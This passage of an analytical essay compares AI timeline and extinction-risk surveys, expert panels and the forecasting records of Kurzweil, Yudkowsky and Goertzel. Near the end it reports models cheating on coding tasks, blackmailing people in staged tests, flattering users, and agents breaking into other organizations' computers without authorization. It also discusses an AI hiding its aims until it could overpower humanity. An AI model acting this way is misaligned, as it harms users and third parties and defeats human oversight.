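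AI Impacts collected the answers to its fourth survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in one of six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2042. In the 2016 survey, the date was 2061.

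AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the third survey, which had 2,778 respondents, as the largest of its kind.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Difference |
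|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than HLMI, but the respondents put it decades later. This doesn't mean that any one respondent was inconsistent, because AI Impacts asked some people about tasks and others about occupations. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the difference is so large, though the definitions and the way it asked the questions may explain part of it. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of the tests that AI keeps passing, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers.

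Whatever the cause, the wording changes respondents' answers by more than most of the disagreements people use these surveys to settle. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is 13 years earlier than the 2024 respondents' date for HLMI, but 69 years earlier than their date for full automation. His and Goertzel's forecasts therefore look somewhat too early compared with the HLMI date, and far too early compared with the date for full automation.

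The trend towards earlier dates is also less steady than the AI Impacts series suggests. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. The survey covered a different group, so the results aren't directly comparable, but researchers were already taking a date like 2042 seriously before ChatGPT.

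With a 10% response rate, the results also depend on who replied. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether people who worry about AI were more likely to respond than otherwise similar colleagues. The 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used. Selection could also skew the predicted dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

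### How much danger they see

AI Impacts asks AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to this question from the 2023 survey. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. In 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

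The median doubled but the mean barely moved, and the doubling may reflect only a small change of opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people switch from one answer to the other. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%.

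About 95% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a lower probability than Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because his forecast is about superintelligence built with present methods and the survey question had no such condition. But he is clearly at the edge of the field, and he and Kurzweil disagree much more than two typical researchers do.

A median can also hide how divided opinion is. If 49 of 100 researchers said 1%, two said 10% and 49 said 60%, the median would be 10% although almost nobody gave that answer. The actual answers from 2024 were more evenly spread: 49% of respondents gave less than 10%, 25% gave at least 10% but less than 25%, and 26% gave 25% or more.

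Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 large language models, and their answers show what agreement around 10% would look like. Their median was 10%, the same as the researchers' in 2024, but the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the danger itself, since the models were trained on many of the same texts and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk worries that such models may convey a consensus that people don't have.

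Individual researchers are also uncertain. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. So a researcher can expect AI to be beneficial, as Goertzel does, and still see a serious risk of catastrophe.

A combined forecast of when HLMI will arrive doesn't show whether researchers disagree with each other or are each unsure. Suppose one researcher is sure that HLMI will arrive in 2035 and another is sure it will arrive in 2095. Their average forecast is the same as that of two researchers who both give each year a 50% chance. The first pair has a disagreement to argue about, but the second pair already agrees and needs more evidence.

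Some critics think the risk question creates the fear it measures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to asking about extinction in this way. A study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, described by Portfolio, gives this some support, since only 3% named existential risk when asked to give their main concern in their own words. But someone can think that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and still worry more about something likelier. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents also disagreed about which pace of development over the next five years made them most hopeful, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

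Even the same figure can refer to different dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. AI Impacts' 10% has no deadline and includes disempowerment. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of AI causing more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years at 10%, unless developers add more safeguards. A bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so someone could accept the MIT figure and still consider extinction practically impossible.

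### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts of when AGI would arrive. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which the AI had to outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues in every mainly non-physical occupation.

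Panelists first estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median expert said 80%. Assuming this would happen, they then estimated when. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), not 50%, and would expect the chance to reach 50% only after that date.

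The panel's demanding definition of AGI is probably only one of the reasons its date is later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042. The survey's HLMI is harder to achieve than the panel's AGI in two respects: it covers physical as well as mental tasks, and it requires machines to be cheaper than people. The panel's question also required most panelists to recognize AGI when it came, which could delay the date. And the panelists may have thought harder than the survey's respondents. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of reasons.

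A few months later, in October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI and got very different answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported the results. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and 4% thought it impossible. The median answer was therefore within five years, close to Kurzweil's 2029. The poll was small and its sample may be unusual. Still, if a fifth of researchers think AGI already exists, some of the disagreement about its date must be about what the word means.

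The superforecasters' date for AGI, 2047, is slightly earlier than the experts', even though superforecasters were much less worried about AI than experts in the 2022 tournament. As in the 2023 experiment, the dispute seems to be less about when such AI will arrive than about what it will do.

Careful surveys can also go wrong. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match. Readers pointed out that its report had treated the answers as probabilities, and the institute revised the text, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who expected 60% of the panel to choose moderate progress would answer 60% even if they were certain that progress would be moderate.

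The experts on the panel also disagree among themselves. In 2025, the quarter most confident in AI gave it at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous math problems, by 2040, while the least confident quarter gave it 30% or less.

### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Severin Field surveyed AI experts to find the causes of the split in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew these ideas least were the least concerned about catastrophe. He asked when people should build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible", and compared the answers by career.

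*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarizes his results as two polarized camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and thinks disaster unlikely, and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and thinks disaster likely. This is close to the dispute between Goertzel and Yudkowsky over whether an AGI's makers could shape its goals, although Goertzel also thinks of AGI as an agent and expects to bring it up well.

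Some of the unconcerned might worry if they read more. An engineer who has never considered that an AI might resist being switched off could change their mind on hearing the argument. But worry may also lead people to read, since those already worried about AI have a reason to read about it that people who find the idea silly lack. A person's job could explain both, because someone who joins a safety team will learn its vocabulary and spend the day with worried colleagues.

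Another problem with Field's measure is that the main ideas of AI safety come mostly from people who are concerned about AI, so testing familiarity with them partly tests how much someone has read by one side. A survey could also test experts on the economics of how slowly factories and offices adopt new technology, and might find that the most worried know the least about it.

The skeptics in the 2023 experiment learned the other side's arguments but hardly changed their views. This is evidence that learning the arguments isn't enough to change people's views, though these skeptics may have been unusually hard to persuade. A better test would pick researchers at random, teach half of them the arguments on both sides, and then compare the two halves' views.

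### What prominent researchers say, and what they will sign

*The Economics of p(doom)* listed the estimates of several well-known people in 2025. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, was at 0%. Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano were at about 50%, and Yudkowsky was at almost 100%. Hinton's September 2026 estimate of 10% covers only a decade, so it doesn't mean he has become less worried. He also told the BBC, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

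Others spoke up that month after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman collected some of their estimates in a skeptical essay, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates makes no sense because they cover different periods and assume different policies.

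The people who speak publicly are also not a representative sample of their colleagues. Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research conducted with current and former employees of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are overrepresented.

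A joint paper is harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few outspoken people, because everyone who signs it has to accept the wording. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, but not LeCun. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

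The paper defines an intelligence explosion as years of progress happening in months or less. Chan and colleagues discuss a quantity r that plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's k. r compares the growth in research labor from better AI with the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up as long as r is above 1.

Unlike Yudkowsky, they give numbers for it. They cite an analysis of historical data from three areas of AI research, which found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

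That is better evidence than an analogy with a nuclear reactor, but it assumes that a past relationship will still hold after machines replace the researchers. Yudkowsky criticized Kurzweil for this kind of extrapolation. Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial and list several things that could slow progress, including a shortage of data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can take three months or more. The most serious may be limited computing power. Nobody knows whether experiments need proportionally more of it as AI models grow, but if they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

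The signatories could therefore agree that an intelligence explosion is possible, that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that the result could include a permanent loss of human control. The abstract gives no probability for any of this, so someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% could both sign.

They were more specific about what governments should do. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by an AI governance research center, they want auditors inside the leading companies and regular reports on how much AI research is automated. They also want governments to develop ways to slow the process, such as a speed limit on capability growth, the option of shutting down dangerous experiments, and international agreements to pace progress if needed. These measures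 fall well short of the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares demand.

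## Their predictions checked against events

Most of what the surveys cover hasn't happened yet, so nobody can say whose answers were right. But Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Kurzweil have been making predictions for decades, and some of the dates they predicted have passed.

### What makes a prediction easy to score

A prediction is easiest to score if it has a date, a measurable outcome, a probability, and a judge other than its author. Without a date, the author can always ask for more time, and if the outcome can't be measured, people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the score. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 computation would be everywhere, so that a student without a computer would rarely be a problem. Volunteers later graded 105 of his statements, and this one divided them most, perhaps because they disagreed about what "everywhere" meant.

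When forecasters give probabilities, we can calculate how much an outcome should change our trust in them. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 16% chance and another gives it 8%. If it happens, someone who trusted them equally should now trust the first twice as much as the second. If it doesn't, they should trust the second more, but only by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. Forecasters sometimes measure these gains in bits, with one bit for each doubling of the odds. The first forecaster could gain one bit here, and the second about an eighth of a bit. Someone who gives no probability can still be right or wrong, but nobody can calculate how much credit they deserve.

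### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Of the three, Kurzweil has made by far the most predictions that critics can check. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in some detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded his own 147 predictions for 2009. Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions*, a review of several futurists' accuracy, quotes the result that admirers usually repeat: 115 were correct and 12 more were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 86%.

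For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine outside volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded them separately. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and the predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the results.

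| Predictions | Graders | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | At most 14% |
| For 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| For 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| For 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

(The volunteers could not decide about the remaining tenth or so.)

Kurzweil graded himself about twice as high as the first volunteers did. Commenters on Armstrong's post suggested several reasons. Kurzweil seemed to call a technology common once people could buy it, while the volunteers wanted it to be in wide use. He may also have known about products they had never heard of. The total also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two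 predictions, so a volunteer could mark the first false and the second true, although the second is almost worthless without the first. A stricter reader, who required every part of a prediction to be basically right, would have given Kurzweil only 10% to 20%.

The percentages also lack a baseline. Armstrong thought even 30% was far better than chance because many of the predictions were quite specific, but he admitted that this was only his impression. A better comparison would be with other people's predictions from 1999. One commenter had marked the predictions he agreed with when he read the book in high school, which would provide one such comparison if he could find his copy.

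Kurzweil may usually be right about what will happen but wrong about when. After seeing the 2019 results, a commenter gave a 15% chance that his predictions come true about ten years late and a 25% chance that everything takes twice as long as he expects. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, which was then 24 years away. A ten-year delay would move that date to 2039, and doubling the wait would move it to 2053. Lateness is a serious fault in his case. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying rates of change because technology businesses so often fail through bad timing.

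His accuracy also varied by subject. The volunteers were unanimous on only five of the predictions for 2019. They judged all five false, and all five were about virtual reality or three-dimensional calls. He was wrong, too, to expect carbon nanotubes to replace silicon chips. But one reader thought he had done much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps arrived roughly when he said they would, and he predicted that neural networks, programs loosely modeled on brain cells, would be in wide use by 2019, at a time when few others would have. This is one reader's impression, not a count, but if it's right, his overall score understates his judgment about AI.

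### Yudkowsky's early dates

In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky proposed to finish a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He wrote that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting it, and that 2010 was "not the most likely date". It was his estimate of the deadline for building AI before someone used nanotechnology to destroy humanity. Armstrong and Sotala, who studied AI predictions in 2012, treat plans as a separate kind of prediction, because someone who offers a plan claims only that it will succeed if people carry it out. Yudkowsky's institute soon dropped much of his plan, so it's unfair to count 2010 as his prediction of when AI would arrive.

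The deadline still depended on a forecast about nanotechnology that proved wrong. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the world would arrive by 2010. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel collected this and other misses in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 2001, Yudkowsky forecast that his institute's AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", but it did not. The same year, the documentation for his programming language, Flare, included a promise that the language would solve problems no other language realistically could.

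Garfinkel says he picked these examples because they were bad, and that a full list would look better. Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time and has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel later said that he should have either dropped his conclusion about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly. But it still matters that Yudkowsky was once very confident a different technology was about to kill everyone.

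*The Plan to Singularity* also contains better predictions, which Garfinkel leaves out. Yudkowsky wrote that AI should first make money as a programmer's tool, because source code is its natural domain, and programming has become one of the main commercial uses of language models. He also thought that building a mind would take a whole industry, since no single project could afford it. After founding his institute, he added a note saying that a private team might manage it. By 2011 he thought the likely course was "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team finds a few deep insights and writes an AI that can reprogram itself. (Garfinkel dates the phrase to 2008, but the page he cites in the collected Hanson and Yudkowsky debates is from the transcript of a live debate in 2011.) Events so far have fitted his earlier view, that AI would take a whole industry, better than his later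 one.

He was also wrong about neural networks. In the plan, he denied that intelligence was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", which is a fairly good description of how companies now build language models. He remained skeptical of neural networks for years and later admitted this was a mistake. He had not backed the main alternative, AI built from logical rules, either. In 2008 he wrote that such AI would never become generally intelligent, even on a computer the size of the moon.

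A MIRI employee has replied that the kind of AI was never central to Yudkowsky's case. He compared the case to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. You can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison is fair if you know that a much stronger player is trying to beat you, but Goertzel and Kurzweil doubt that a superintelligence would be playing against people at all.

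### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky's best forecast has a date, a measurable outcome, an outside judge and a probability. In November 2021 he and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano settled on less than 8%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Christiano confirmed the result even though it counted against his forecast, according to a comment on his *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

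Christiano had agreed in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit. If you had thought there was a 10% chance that Yudkowsky understood AI better than Christiano, one bit would double your odds from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. One commenter thought even this was far too large a change, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change your mind by less.

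Christiano also said beforehand how an early gold medal would change his other opinions. He would raise his probability of AI powerful enough to transform the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that an early gold medal would mean progress depended mainly on how hard people worked on a problem, rather than on slow, smooth improvement that everyone could see coming.

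But the forecast is a weak test of what is special in Yudkowsky's view. One commenter sided with him for different reasons, and thought most people working on neural networks would have given a probability above 16%. So the result favors anyone who expected fast progress. Yudkowsky and Christiano had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could bet more. They couldn't find one that would be settled "before the end of days", as Christiano put it.

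### What Goertzel has staked

Goertzel has made fewer predictions that can be checked. None of his projects, from Webmind to OpenCog and Hyperon, has produced AGI. This is some evidence that designing a mind by hand is harder than he hoped, but it isn't a failed forecast unless he gave a date.

Goertzel makes two claims that events can test. He expects AGI around 2029 or a little sooner, and he says that scaled-up language models will not get there. He gives no probability for either, so events could show that he was wrong but not how badly. A commenter on his 2025 essay, who agrees with him about language models, put the chance that any system based on them will ever be a reliable human-level AGI at 1%, so the size of that commenter's error could be measured if one succeeds.

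His two claims are also in some tension. He argues that the hardware, software and science trends behind language models will soon produce something better. He may be right, but much of the reason for taking 2029 seriously is how quickly language models themselves have improved. If they are a dead end, their success is a poor guide to when a different kind of system will work.

### Dates and routes, as of late 2026

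Kurzweil's prediction of AGI in 2029 looks much more reasonable than it did in 2005. AI researchers' forecasts have moved closer to it since 2016, and AI systems won Olympiad gold before most forecasters expected it. This evidence favors Kurzweil over people who thought human-level AI was centuries away. It does less to settle his dispute with Yudkowsky, who objected that nobody could work out the date from a graph, not that 2029 was too early. If AGI did arrive in 2029, Kurzweil would deserve much credit for naming the year so far ahead, but one correct date could still be luck, especially since he has named so many.

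None of the three predicted how companies would get this far, which was by training very large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and then training them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Kurzweil was right that cheap computing would be decisive and that neural networks would matter, but he expected engineers to copy their designs from brain scans, which contributed very little. Yudkowsky was right that AI would owe little to neuroscience, but he wrongly expected most of the progress to come from a few insights. Garfinkel points out that Hanson came closer on this point, having argued that computing power and data would matter more than Yudkowsky thought, although Hanson didn't foresee today's systems either. So far, systems with much less design in them have overtaken Goertzel's hand-designed architectures.

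This evidence covers only the route AI has taken so far, and AGI might still need something new. But the route affects the rest of their arguments. Goertzel's hopes for Hyperon don't carry over to the systems that companies are building. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected disaster when he thought programmers would write an AI line by line, and he still expects it now that they train one. Critics find it suspicious that his conclusion stayed the same when the facts changed so much.

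It is less suspicious if the old argument never depended on how people would build the AI. MIRI holds that giving a superintelligence the right goals would be hard even if its makers understood every part, and harder still with a network that nobody understands. That position is consistent, but trained networks also learn from vast amounts of human writing, which the AIs Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 did not. That could make human values easier to instill. His argument about gradient descent is meant to show that it doesn't, so his case now depends mostly on that argument.

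### The speed of takeoff

Progress up to late 2026 has been fast but not sudden. Several companies have released a series of models, each built with more computing power, and people have had some time to use and study most of them. This is roughly what Goertzel and Kurzweil expected for the years before AGI. It differs greatly from the view Yudkowsky defended in a 2008 debate with Hanson. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, he suggested that once an AI had advanced nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week.

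Yet gradual progress doesn't rule out a hard takeoff later. Yudkowsky's feedback loop needs AI that can do AI research itself, so his prediction hasn't been tested yet. If Chan and colleagues are right about how soon such AI will arrive, it may be tested within a few years.

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky listed events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, which could help tell the two views apart sooner. They included the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. Neither has happened. A long economic boom set off by AI would make Yudkowsky's picture less likely. The lack of a boom would be harder to interpret, because people who think AI will spread slowly don't expect one soon either. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win before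 2045 unless the world ended, and that the bet would have to pay out just before it did.

### Compliant models and disobedient agents

On values, both sides can point to how current systems behave. Models usually do what people ask, and an AI company relied on this in an essay against Yudkowsky and Soares. A LessWrong user who signs as S.K. reposted the essay with objections. Millions of people use chatbots every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and developers keep giving them new tools. Yet the company says people rarely, if ever, catch chatbots plotting to kill anyone. It adds that models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

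Yudkowsky and Soares's own list includes models that cheated on programming tasks, blackmailed people in staged scenarios or flattered users into delusions. They take these behaviors as evidence of the strange drives that they think training was bound to create. The company answered that the behaviors are rare, and that they are ordinary human vices, which you would expect from a system trained on human writing. S.K. replied that human vices are not much comfort, since humans have committed genocide.

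In 2026, after the essay appeared, AI companies disclosed more serious cases. Some of their agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) had done things nobody authorized, including breaking into other organizations' computers during tests. Yudkowsky would say that training had taught these agents to succeed at the task, and that they respected limits only when the limits didn't get in the way. On this reading, a more capable agent with the same training would do the same thing on a larger scale.

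Goertzel has long warned against AIs built to pursue narrow rewards, so he could take the incidents as a reason to build AIs differently and raise them better. Kurzweil might compare the incidents to early computer viruses, which defenders learned to contain. The company could say that people found these failures while they were still small enough to fix.

The incidents are clearly evidence against the view that training had already made AI obedient. They also count against Goertzel's stronger claim that greater intelligence tends to bring better values, because some of the most capable agents were involved. They don't refute that claim, since capable agents get harder tasks and wider access, and so more opportunities to misbehave. Nor do they show that an AI would want people dead. An agent that breaks into a computer to finish a task has a goal that matches its instructions too closely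 in one way and not closely enough in another. Yudkowsky claims that this kind of mismatch becomes fatal in a superintelligence, but no incident so far has involved a system that could have taken over.

### Can anyone test Yudkowsky's forecast in time?

The company's main complaint was that nobody could ever prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. It argued that a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should predict something about existing AIs, and that if it makes predictions only about superintelligence, it is unfalsifiable in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. The company compared this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but shouldn't be believed without some specific reason.

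Yudkowsky replies that the danger itself makes the decisive test impossible. An AI has little to gain by trying to defeat humanity until it is strong enough to succeed. Engineers can therefore experiment only on weaker systems, and their methods have to work the first time on the stronger one. S.K. similarly argues that present models can't keep running without people, so the fact that they haven't rebelled is little evidence of what they would do if they no longer needed us.

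This is a good reason to expect incomplete evidence, but not to expect none. The company objected that there is a wide range of abilities between a helpless AI and one that can take over the world. Its example was Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not conquer humanity. If AIs spend years at that level, people will see how they use their power and can correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if you raise dragons, it doesn't matter much how fast they grow, because once they are grown they will roast you. That is true if nobody learns to tame them, but people might use the extra years to learn how.

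Both sides also have to accept that if an event would count as evidence for a theory, its absence must count at least slightly against it. Suppose Yudkowsky's theory had given a 90% chance that companies would disclose serious unauthorized actions by the end of 2026, and a rival theory had given 50%. The disclosures would then have multiplied the odds in his favor by 1.8, while their absence would have cut those odds to a fifth. His theory would have been far from unfalsifiable, since the absence of disclosures would have hurt it much more than the disclosures helped. But these numbers are invented, and unless each side states its own beforehand, both can say afterwards that they expected whatever happened.

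Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of disaster at around 50% in the early 2010s, but by 2022 Yudkowsky was almost certain of it. The change would be easier to trust if he had said which events would have moved him back towards 50%.

### How well groups have predicted AI

Armstrong and Sotala found in 2012 that no kind of predictor stood out, so credentials did not identify anyone as an expert on when AI would arrive. AI Impacts (2014) found that public predictions made before and after 2000 had similar distributions. Those made before 1980 looked more optimistic, although a larger early survey did not.

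Experts have promised AI too soon in some periods more than in others. According to Open Philanthropy (2016), the worst hype lasted from 1956 to 1973, and people often exaggerate how much there was even then. Afterwards, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early failures had embarrassed the field. Enthusiasm in the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

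More recently, forecasters have made the opposite mistake. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants had given to the AI results that occurred. The first three were scores on standard tests of competition mathematics (MATH), knowledge of many academic subjects (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY).

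| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups thought the results unlikely, and the superforecasters were further off. But both groups expected too much progress on clean hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Yudkowsky gave the Olympiad result a 16% chance, about seven times the superforecasters' figure, even though he made his forecast several months earlier.

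The four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this one surprise raised all the scores. Multiplying the four ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but it would be a mistake for this reason. It's safer to treat the four as a single result that favors the experts by a factor of two to four.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Group medians were more accurate than individuals but still didn't beat the trend rule. This may lend some support to Kurzweil, whose method is to extend trends. The institute warns, however, that the rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned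 rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, whereas a takeoff, if it happened, would be a rapid change.

### From short-term success to long-term trust

Accuracy on the tournament's early questions did not show whose views about existential risk to trust, although the organizers had hoped it would. The correlations between this accuracy and participants' estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold noticeably different views about the dangers from the least accurate quarter.

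Forecasting skill may still be useful over the long term despite this result. The participants were all fairly good and scored close together, so any correlation between skill and risk estimates would have been hard to detect. Most of the 38 questions were also about subjects other than AI. For now, though, the result rules out arguing that we should adopt superforecasters' low estimates of the danger from AI simply because they have the best records, or that the worried experts must be right about extinction because they did better on the AI tests.

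A good record should count most where the long-term forecast depends on the same knowledge as the short-term one. Someone who predicted the Olympiad result has shown some sense of how fast AI is improving, which is relevant to when AGI will come but much less relevant to what an AGI would want. Kurzweil's successes with software are a reason to take his 2029 forecast seriously, but not to expect people to merge with machines by 2045, particularly as he did so badly on devices that people wear or put in their bodies. Yudkowsky's failed dates from 2001 count against his early confidence about timing. They count less against his argument that an AI would protect whatever goals it had, which contains no date.

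The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, so if he does, the experts will outscore the superforecasters by about three bits on a logarithmic score. In that case, Goertzel and Kurzweil, who both expect AGI by about 2029, will have a much better claim than either group to have predicted it.

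## How much another thinker's disagreement should change your confidence

Track records don't show which of Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Kurzweil to believe about superintelligence, and most readers can't check all the arguments themselves. But readers know that three able people who have studied the subject for decades disagree. Philosophers have used much simpler examples to work out whether knowing about such a disagreement should make anyone less confident, and by how much.

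### The restaurant bill

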